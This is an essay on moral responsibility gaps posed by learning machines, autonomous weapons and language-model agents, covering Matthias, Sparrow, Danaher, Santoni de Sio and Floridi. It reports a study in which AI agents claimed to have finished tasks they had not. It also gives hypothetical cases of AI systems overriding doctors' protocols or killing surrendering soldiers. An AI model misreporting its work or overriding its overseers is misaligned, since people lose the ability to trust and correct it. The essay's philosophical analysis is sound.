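# Who is responsible when machines decide: responsibility gaps and Floridi's account of technical agents

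## What moral responsibility requires and where a gap can open

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm, blame seems called for, and no one meets the conditions for being blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that nobody has enough control over some of their actions to be fairly blamed for them. Robert Sparrow extended the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. The philosopher Luciano Floridi instead treats these machines as a source of good and harm in their own right, between human intention and natural accident.

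Other philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is misplaced. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent. Some of this disagreement is about machines, but much of it arises because "responsible" has several meanings, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another.

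### The senses of "responsible"

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a laboratory scientist who is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks, and colleagues die. She is causally responsible, meaning that her stumble is part of how the deaths came about, but this sense of responsibility carries no moral judgement. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, point out that people also call the sun responsible for melting candle wax, without expecting it to explain itself.

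Now suppose the scientist drops the tube on purpose to kill her colleagues. She is blameworthy, meaning that she deserves blame for a wrong, usually because she acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently. A blameworthy person is an appropriate target of disapproval or punishment, even if no one punishes her. She must have been causally involved in some way, even if she only gave an order, but people are often causally involved without being blameworthy, as the scientist was when she stumbled.

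A person is answerable when others can properly demand an explanation and a justification from them. Coeckelbergh and Loh treat answerability as the root meaning of "responsibility". On their account, a person answers for something, to some authority, towards whoever was affected, under some set of norms. In their example, a thief answers for a stolen book to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people affected by an automated decision may demand reasons for it, and that their claim to those reasons is itself a ground for making AI systems explainable.

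A person can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. The director of the laboratory may owe the families an explanation of why the poison was in a glass tube, even if she followed every rule. According to the survey article *Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard thinks that giving reasons in this way resolves some apparent gaps. That seems right for families who wanted an explanation, but much less so for those who wanted someone to blame.

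Liability is a duty to pay or make repair, and it may exist without blameworthiness. The law often links the two. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes legal responsibility for machine failures as depending on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. Strict liability removes that link, because the injured party need not prove fault. Matthias remarks in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, liability included. This is convenient, but it obscures the possibility that someone, such as an insurer, should pay for a harm even though no one deserves blame for it.

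Finally, a forward-looking duty is what someone ought to see to from now on, typically because of their role. For example, the scientist should check her tubes for cracks before anything goes wrong. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, once the time for doing the duty has passed, she becomes a candidate for praise if she did it and for blame if she didn't. A responsibility gap is not a shortage of such duties. Lauwaert and Oimann think the developers of autonomous systems have to consider bad effects even more carefully than other engineers, because they often cannot predict what the system will decide.

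### Control and knowledge

The conditions for blame go back to Aristotle, who held that an action must originate in the agent and that the agent must not be ignorant of what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the usual modern form, in which control and knowledge are each necessary for blame and together sufficient.

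The control condition is that the person could have influenced or avoided the outcome. A chief executive is responsible for her company's poor results because she could have made other decisions, but she isn't responsible for the weather, even if it hurt the company's results.

A person who lacks control at the moment of harm can still be to blame, though. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have arranged another way home while he was still sober. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. Someone other than the driver can also be indirectly to blame, such as a person who sabotaged the car. The two sides' main disagreements include how far back a machine's error can be traced in this way, and to whom.

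The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver who didn't know the rule about red lights, ran one and caused an accident. She is still responsible, because drivers should know the rule.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds that the knowledge required for responsibility can be fairly general. An oil company executive meets this requirement if she should have known that crews were likely to make mistakes such as skipping procedures when they had strong reasons to hurry, even if she did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure.

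New technology makes it harder to judge what someone should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of a programmer who released an early computer worm, code that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but hardly anyone had experience of worms then, so it is debatable whether he was negligent.

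Some philosophers list more conditions than control and knowledge. The *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry separates causal influence from the freedom to choose, though both are already part of control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that a responsible party must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is why a young child is exempt from blame. An adult who is a moral agent may still have a justification or an excuse. A man who breaks a promise to help a friend move because his own mother needs urgent care has a justification, and someone who was coerced has an excuse. Control and knowledge also come in degrees, and so does responsibility on Coeckelbergh and Loh's account.

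The same party must also meet both conditions. The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, whose work is discussed in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that accountability is coherent only where the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. Large organisations often split the two between different people. Thompson observes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it, though he adds that they usually should have.

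### Many hands

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm and each did too little to be blamed for the whole. Thompson, who named the problem in 1980, rejects officials' common excuse that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. If that excuse clears one of them, it clears them all, and no one is responsible for something that people plainly did. So he counts an act as a cause even if another act would have had the same result.

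Thompson also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental damage from the oil spill", but somebody failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Even so, he finds that after everyone has been given their share of the blame, the size of the disaster still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did.

Philosophers' favourite example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Philip Pettit, whom *Responsibility Gaps* quotes on the case, stresses that the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, while the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. He sees a shortfall in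 responsibility here, but Lauwaert and Oimann disagree. They think several people were to blame, and the difficulty is finding out who was to blame for what, and how much.

Which reading is better depends on whether the total blame should match the size of the harm. It is not obvious that it should, since leaving a door open is equally careless whether it kills two hundred people or nobody.

A stricter definition of the problem of many hands avoids this difficulty. In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use the term only when a group can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its members can.

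A similar case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of earlier accident reports, and any one of these might have done no lasting harm on its own. Coeckelbergh adds that such systems involve "many things" as well as many hands. A faulty sensor can feed bad data to software that works as intended, and the people who made the sensor may never have met the people who wrote the software.

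A shortfall of blame doesn't need a crowd, or even carelessness. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a three-member committee at a firm that its employees own. The committee will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Say the votes fall like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Would this member cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | no |
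| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | the cut goes ahead |

Every member opposed the pay cut and can point to a consistent voting record. An employee who feels wronged by the cut has trouble finding anyone to complain about.

### What counts as a gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the common definition of a responsibility gap, under which a gap exists exactly if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that a reason to do something implies that one can do it. On this argument, fitting blame can always be assigned, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

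The argument depends on blame being fitting. If blame only seems fitting, the contradiction becomes an ordinary puzzle. A sceptic can try to show that the appearance is mistaken, or can find a person who meets the control and knowledge conditions after all. A believer in gaps has to say that a demand for blame can be reasonable even when nobody could rightly satisfy it. That is a substantial claim but not an absurd one, since people fairly often make reasonable demands that no one can meet.

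*Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions call for. On that view, a gap can be partial. Lauwaert and Oimann, by contrast, hold that finding one responsible person is enough to refute the claim that there is a gap. The two sides can therefore agree that a negligent engineer is responsible and still disagree about whether a gap remains.

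Two other situations look like gaps. In one, somebody is to blame, but we lack the information to find them. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it deserves a telling-off but is long gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI agents, whose maker may be impossible to identify or may be a loose software collective with no central structure. If nobody in the collective knew the field in which the agent would operate, a better search may not help, and the case starts to look like a real gap. Usage is not settled here, either. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) would reserve the label "epistemic responsibility gap" for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and treat misplaced control as a separate problem.

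A plain accident can also be mistaken for a responsibility gap. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The same is true when a careful, sober driver crashes because the sun was in her eyes.

Johannes Himmelreich's test for telling a gap from an accident of this kind is to imagine a human being doing what the machine did. If that person would have been responsible, and in fact no one is, there is a gap. Both *Responsibility Gaps* and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss this test. A flood fails it because a flood isn't the act of any agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to the choice of comparison. A machine with no grasp of moral reasons is more like a small child than a competent adult, and nobody is troubled when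 a small child does damage and no one is to blame. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition, since the choice of comparison helps decide whether a case counts as a gap or an accident.

### An invented case: the emergency call

In a hypothetical case, a hospital service runs an emergency line on which a learning system ranks incoming calls by urgency. A dispatcher sends ambulances in the order of the ranking unless she overrides it. The system keeps adapting to new call data after installation. Some months later, a man having a heart attack without the usual chest pain calls and describes his symptoms accurately. The system ranks his call low, the ambulance goes elsewhere first, and he dies.

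Nobody intended this, and nobody had seen the system make this particular mistake before.

| Party | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system met the testing standard before delivery. It would go on changing with new data, in ways no one could predict call by call. | Limit the learning in advance, or deliver a version that did not adapt. It had no part in handling individual calls. |
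| Hospital service | The system had met the standard and would keep adapting. Any ranking method makes some errors. | Refuse approval, order new tests after installation, set the rules for dispatchers, or switch the system off. |
| Dispatcher | What the caller said, and the low rank. She did not know how the system had changed or why it ranked the call as it did. | Override the rank, with seconds to decide and other calls waiting. |
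| Ranking system | It held data from earlier calls and the details of this one. Whether that amounts to knowing anything is in dispute. | Move a call up or down the list. |

The man's family might want an explanation, compensation, or a change in how the line works, and each request could go to a different party. They might also want someone to blame, but the description omits some of the facts needed to decide who that would be. It does not specify whether people in the field already knew that adaptive ranking systems can get worse at rare conditions, or whether new tests in the months after installation would have included a heart attack without chest pain.

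## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

Matthias starts from the ordinary view that a machine's operator is responsible while it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, whoever lit it is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual passes control from maker to operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do and decide how to use it.

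No one can write a complete manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour after the sale. From this, Matthias builds an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. The makers and operators of an ordinary machine have this control, because the machine follows a fixed specification.
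3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings that its makers cannot fully predict.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or prevent some of the things it does.
5. So neither of them had enough control to be responsible for those things.
6. Nobody else had enough control either.
7. Therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

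Society could avoid the problem by giving up learning machines. Matthias thinks it won't, because simpler programs can't do the same work, so he expects the gap to widen.

### What control the programmer loses

In one of Matthias's cases, a learning lift in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the lift's waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes along the way, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

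He also imagines a Mars vehicle that records what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross. If it drives into a hole, the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle's decision was based on experience it gathered on Mars. In another case, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

Matthias thinks programmers have lost control gradually, as their methods have changed:

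| Kind of system | How it works | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | Follows instructions that she wrote line by line. | Nothing. She can inspect and correct every line. |
| Symbolic system, such as a program for diagnosing engine faults | Draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. | Control over the order of the steps. She can still read and correct the facts and rules. |
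| Neural network | Adjusts the strength of connections between many simple units until its outputs match a set of examples. | The ability to read what the system has learned. She can only test it. |
| Reinforcement learning | Tries out actions, often in the place where it works, and adjusts to the results. | A finished version to test, and any hope of removing all errors in advance. |
| Genetic algorithm | Starts with random candidate solutions, then repeatedly keeps and recombines the best. | Control over which solution emerges. She still decides what the symbols in it mean. |
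| Genetic programming | Evolves a whole program in the same way. | Control over the code itself. |
| Autonomous agent, such as a web crawler or a space probe | Acts on its own, out of her sight. | The chance to notice a fault and step in. |

These losses of control aren't equally serious. Matthias says that losing control over the order of steps is no great problem. Reinforcement learning matters most to his argument because it is the clearest case of a machine changing its rules while people rely on it.

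His remaining example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, fits the argument less well. It is meant for places without a senior pathologist, so nobody is available to check its answers. Its designers made sure that it would rarely miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. A false alarm can do harm, but somebody knowingly accepted that risk and can be asked to defend the choice.

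The argument depends most on the step from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody had enough control over this". The lift's manufacturer could not predict that particular wait, but it could predict that some waits would be very long, and it could have added a rule that no passenger waits more than ten minutes. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistical knowledge is no guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help to settle who is responsible. That seems too quick, because not knowing which crew would skip a procedure did not excuse Thompson's oil executive.

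Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". His critics, who hold that designers, deployers and users remain responsible, think it is the main point. But he is right that the manufacturer has a good excuse if the warnings were clear and the sale was reasonable. That leaves open whether the long wait is a responsibility gap or just an accident.

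Matthias has since emphasised power more. According to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he thinks that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This problem differs from the lift case because a company that ignores the rules may have all the control that blame requires but escape the consequences.

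### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There is no targeting error or confusion about its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the charge and rejects them all.

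The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the people who used it anyway took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

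Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. This works for artillery, because an officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks it also works for the weapons that existed when he was writing, which mostly just guided themselves to a target. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon decides more.

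An army could require a human to approve every attack. Sparrow expects this to work only for a while, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam the radio link, and any country that drops the requirement gains an advantage. Even with the requirement, a pilot who fires at whatever the software labels hostile is relying on the software to identify the enemy.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. For Sparrow, an agent is morally responsible only if we could in principle punish it, and punishment has to make its target suffer. We could fine a robot, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that we took seriously. One test is whether we would feel that we had wronged the robot, and owed it something, if it turned out to be innocent. Nobody would feel this if all that happened to the robot was friction in its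 gears. A machine that passed the test would be a moral person, and we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them but who are too young to be responsible for what they do. He thinks machines will be in this position for the foreseeable future.

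Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he does not accept the gap as one more misfortune of war. In his view, killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He allows for exceptions, because accidents happen in war, but he thinks it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. An army could name an officer to take the blame, but this would be unjust to the officer. Sparrow therefore concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

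The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats this argument as the fullest version of the objection that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. But the argument depends most on an earlier claim, that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This is plausible when the agent is a competent adult, because the adult takes on the blame. A child soldier doesn't take on any blame, so it is unclear why the child's partial autonomy should remove blame from the commander. If an officer sends a nine-year-old into a village with a rifle, most people would hold the officer responsible for whatever the child does, even if the officer had little control over it.

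### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious wrong want someone to punish, but that when a robot causes the harm, often nobody will deserve it. He expected robots to cause more harm as they do more, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaced. The robots won't deserve punishment, because they lack the mental states that culpability requires, and in many cases their makers won't deserve it either.

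Danaher distinguishes this from a compensation gap, in which nobody has to pay the victim. Lawmakers can fill that gap fairly easily, with strict liability or an insurance fund, but compensation doesn't give people the punishment they were looking for.

Danaher holds that a person deserves retribution only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence isn't enough, so a retribution gap can arise more easily than the gap Matthias described. An engineer who carelessly skipped a test, for example, may well be blameworthy without deserving retribution. Danaher adds that large teams build most sophisticated robots, so each member's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the harm.

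People might get some satisfaction from punishing a robot, but it would rest on a mistake. Danaher compares this to a scene in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Punishing robots would also give companies a reason to build humanlike robots that draw blame away from the company.

A more serious proposal would treat a company's executives like military commanders, who can be responsible for crimes committed by their troops. If the law set this rule in advance, executives would have a reason to be careful, and punishing them would be fairer. But Danaher points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines even though he was allegedly unaware of them. An equally strict rule for robot makers could punish people who don't deserve it and delay products that would save lives, such as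 safer cars.

One objection to calling this a gap is that if nobody deserves punishment and nobody receives it, even a strict believer in retribution has nothing to complain about. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he means is between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. He worries that it could lead people to punish scapegoats, or to lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also notes that opponents of retribution might welcome the gap as a chance to reform criminal justice. Unlike Sparrow, he isn't arguing against using the machines.

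Danaher's argument therefore depends most on the psychological premise that people will still want to punish someone when no one is culpable. His evidence for this comes mostly from research on how people punish other people.

### Four gaps

The arguments so far are all about blame or punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this is too narrow. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the gap in blame as a new and intractable problem, when large bureaucracies produced similar gaps long before machines could learn. They distinguish four gaps, which have different causes:

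| Gap | What goes missing | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Many people contribute, and the system is hard to predict and understand, so each of them may have a legitimate excuse. |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The system is opaque, the chain of decisions is long, and companies keep their methods secret. |
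| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Professional roles are unclear, and people lack awareness, training or motivation. |

In the emergency-call case, a man died because a learning system ranked his call too low. If nobody could reasonably have known that such systems can get worse at recognising rare conditions, the developer, the managers and the dispatcher may all have good excuses, and there may be a culpability gap. Otherwise, any managers who failed to order new tests are probably to blame.

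The moral accountability gap is more certain. The dispatcher can tell the family that she followed the ranking, but not why it put him so low. Better explanation software might close this gap by letting the family know what happened, but it wouldn't make anyone blameworthy.

If the hospital service is a public body, there may be a public accountability gap as well. The ranking is in effect a policy about who waits for an ambulance, and if officials had written it, citizens could ask them to defend it. But the developer's software derived this policy from the call data, and the officials who approved it may not be able to explain it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention real cases in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

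The active responsibility gap arises before anyone dies. Suppose the developer assumes that the hospital service will retest the system, the service assumes that the developer is monitoring it, and so nobody checks it. This is a serious failure, but someone is still to blame, since people are often blameworthy for neglecting a duty they should have recognised. An active responsibility gap can therefore be evidence *against* a culpability gap.

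The fourfold division depends most on the premise that a loss of any of these kinds of responsibility should count as a responsibility gap. A sceptic could accept that AI makes decisions harder to explain and duties easier to neglect, but still deny that it ever leads to a harm that calls for blame when nobody is blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable, but think others could be closed by making people aware of a system's limits and of their own duties. In their view, a military commander who has that knowledge and still deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for the civilians it kills.

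### Agents that act over many steps

Much of the recent writing concerns language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. A McKinsey survey cited in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) found that 23% of respondents were scaling up agent systems and another 39% were experimenting with them.

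Matthias's premise that the machine rewrites its own rules doesn't fit these agents well, because the underlying model usually stays fixed while people use it. Recent authors focus instead on how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent saves her little work if she approves every reply, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may learn too late that it revealed something confidential.

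Baum and colleagues think the person in charge of an agent has to answer for its actions, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They think she should set rules and limits beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and then revise them in light of what it does. A correspondent harmed by the agent could then demand an explanation from her. But having to answer for the agent would not show that she deserves blame, so a culpability gap could remain.

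*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent. This is true, but it shows very little, since drivers don't have complete control over their cars and are still to blame for many crashes. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) claims, more specifically, that when an agent acts as a person's representative and partly on its own initiative, she has less control over what it does in her name and also knows less about it. The paper calls this a "proxy gap".

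Some evidence suggests that the loss of knowledge is real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents for two weeks. In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. Someone who relied on such a report would have a decent excuse the first time, but the excuse gets weaker as the problem becomes better known.

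Several agents acting together can also cause harm that doesn't trace to any single decision. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* recommends recording where each action came from, so that investigators can work out who was responsible for what. Such records would help identify who is to blame, but only in cases where someone is.

In other cases, it may be impossible to find an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an agent could keep running after its owner has died, or that its owner could hide behind anonymous shell companies. A hidden owner may still be blameworthy. A dead owner is a harder case, especially if the agent was harmless for years and then did something he had no reason to expect.

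Sparrow's argument that the machine itself can't be responsible relied on the idea that machines can't suffer. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues instead that language models can't be morally responsible for what they produce, because they generate text by drawing each piece from a set of probabilities and never commit themselves to anything. If this is right, a defender of responsibility gaps can rule out the machine as the responsible party without a theory of punishment.

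*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* accepts that there is a gap but is less settled about the machine. People who are told something expect the speaker to take responsibility for it, and the paper argues that treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy doesn't meet this expectation. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really say anything, or we need a broader idea of responsibility.

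Others who write about the same agents think people help to create the gap. AIhub argues that describing software as a moral agent, when it merely works independently, lets people deflect responsibility. *Behind the Paper* adds that blurred roles can erode accountability even when many people are still involved. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that regulators can still hold companies responsible for their autonomous systems, despite the problems of knowledge and control.

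### An impossibility theorem

The most ambitious restatement is mathematical. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, imagine a group of AI agents that reallocates a hospital's ventilators according to its own forecasts, overriding the doctors' protocol, and a patient dies. They propose four conditions for dividing up the responsibility:

- Only those who causally contributed to the outcome get a share.
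- Nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one party gets a share that isn't trivial.
- The shares add up to 100%.

They prove that these conditions can't all hold once the AI agents are autonomous enough. The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop, as when a doctor's decisions affect the agents' forecasts, which in turn affect the doctor's next decisions. An agent's autonomy, *A*, is a number between 0 and 1. It is the product of two numbers, one measuring how much the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and the other measuring how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

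Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that there are some outcomes nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *A*, where *A* is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in it. By the second condition, nobody's share can be larger than that. The shares of all *n* members of the loop therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*), which is less than 100% whenever *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

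For a doctor and two AI agents, *n* is 3 and the threshold is two-thirds. If *A* is 0.8, each of the three can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, so at least 40% belongs to nobody. Requiring the shares to add up to only half would raise the threshold to about 0.83, but the same problem would occur above that level.

All 3,000 simulated systems behaved as the theorem predicts. This checks the mathematics but doesn't show that real hospitals resemble the model. The proof sketch also takes a doubtful step from "has little information about the outcome" to "can only give it a low probability". Someone who knows nothing about how an agent works can still be confident of an outcome that almost always happens.

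The theorem depends most on combining the cap on each share of responsibility with the requirement that the shares add up to 100%. The cap is hard to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. When he pulled the trigger, the probability of a death was one in six. Under the cap, he would bear at most a sixth of the responsibility and nobody would bear the rest, although he is plainly to blame and no AI is involved.

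## Floridi on technical agents as a third source of good and harm

Arguments for a responsibility gap are about who is to blame for a harm. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, start with the victim instead. They define an action as evil if it damages someone or something severely and unnecessarily, whether or not anybody deserves blame for it. An earthquake that buries a village is therefore evil in this sense, as it is for philosophers of religion who ask how a good God could allow such things.

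### Artificial evil

Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which people bring about, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as floods and disease. Floridi and Sanders point out that technology keeps turning natural evils into moral ones. If anyone died of smallpox in the future, for example, somebody would be at fault. After a disaster, people now immediately look for someone who could have prevented it.

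Floridi and Sanders think technology also adds a new kind of evil, so not all evil will eventually be moral evil. In one of their examples, a patient dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. In another, a monitor restarts during surgery because its software conflicts with other programs. They think that when we call such an event "bad luck" or a "technical incident", we only admit that we don't understand it.

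To account for these cases, they classify the agents that cause harm. An agent is any system that acts on its surroundings. It is artificial if it depends on people at least to come into existence. It is autonomous if it has some control over its own states, senses and responds to its surroundings, and pursues its goals without anyone directly intervening.

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
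| Autonomous | A person, an animal, an angel, a god, an extraterrestrial | A web-searching program, an expert system, a software virus, a robot |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake, a nuclear fission | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil is any evil that a responsible, autonomous natural agent (in practice, a person) produces. Natural evil comes from things like floods, and also from autonomous natural agents who aren't directly responsible for it, such as a healthy carrier who unknowingly spreads a disease. Artificial evil is any evil that an artificial agent produces, whether or not the agent is autonomous.

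Technical agents are autonomous artificial agents, meaning programs and robots that act without step-by-step human direction. Traffic and inflation are artificial agents too, but not technical agents. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) adds that artificial agents can do "artificial good".

### Is artificial evil just human evil at one remove?

The obvious objection is that people make artificial agents, so artificial evil is just a form of moral evil. Floridi and Sanders compare this objection to blaming God for earthquakes. One possible reply is that even believers call earthquakes natural evils, not divine ones. But Floridi and Sanders admit that this reply is weak, because what we call an evil doesn't determine who is responsible for it.

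Their better reply treats the two kinds of artificial agent differently. Pollution, like a tool, depends directly on what people do. Floridi and Sanders concede that people are accountable for this kind of evil and that it reduces to moral evil. But an autonomous artificial agent follows rules that don't depend on human intervention, so they compare its makers to parents. People may partly blame parents for what their child does, but responsibility doesn't normally pass from children to parents.

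The concession weakens their argument more than they seem to notice. Traffic is one of their examples of an artificial agent that isn't autonomous, so by their own account the patient in the delayed ambulance is a victim of moral evil. The monitor that restarts during surgery doesn't look very autonomous either, and somebody probably should have checked that its software worked with the other programs. The best remaining cases are systems that learn or otherwise direct themselves, roughly the machines Matthias wrote about three years later.

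The comparison with parents has the same weakness as Sparrow's, because a program can't take on the blame as a grown-up child can. Floridi and Sanders accept this and then compare artificial agents to pets, which can do a lot of damage without being responsible for it. But people often hold a dog's owner responsible for what the dog does, so this comparison supports the objection.

Floridi and Sanders therefore need a reason to think that sometimes nobody is responsible. They rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. The philosopher John Kekes had argued that agents can be morally responsible even for evil actions they didn't choose, and he gave up the principle in such cases. Floridi and Sanders would rather keep it and accept that some evil actions, which they call "gratuitous", reflect badly on no one.

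This follows if the makers couldn't have prevented the harm, but the argument doesn't show how often that happens. Floridi and Sanders mention programs that make some decisions at random. They say that someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for what you decide by tossing it, even if they sold it as a decision-making device. That is reasonable for a coin, but a company that sold a hospital a coin for deciding which emergency calls to answer first would bear a lot of responsibility, even though it couldn't predict the result of any toss.

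Floridi later gave better examples. In one, a drone no longer under human control kills a family in Afghanistan after mistaking them for terrorists. Another is a real case from September 2008, when Google News picked up an undated reprint of a 2002 article about United Airlines' risk of bankruptcy. Other news services spread the story, automated trading programs reacted, and the airline's share price fell from $12 to $3. The price recovered to $9.62 by the end of the day, but the company was still worth $300 million less than before.

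Nobody intended the crash, and the programs traded too fast for anyone to step in. Still, somebody had decided to let them trade on unchecked headlines. The case shows that technical agents can turn a small mistake into a large harm, but it is much less clear that nobody was to blame.

### When a program counts as an agent

A lot so far has depended on the word "autonomous", which Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to make precise in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They use the idea of a level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features used to describe a system. Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence relies on choosing such a level, since the judge sees only typed replies and a machine's appearance can't count against it.

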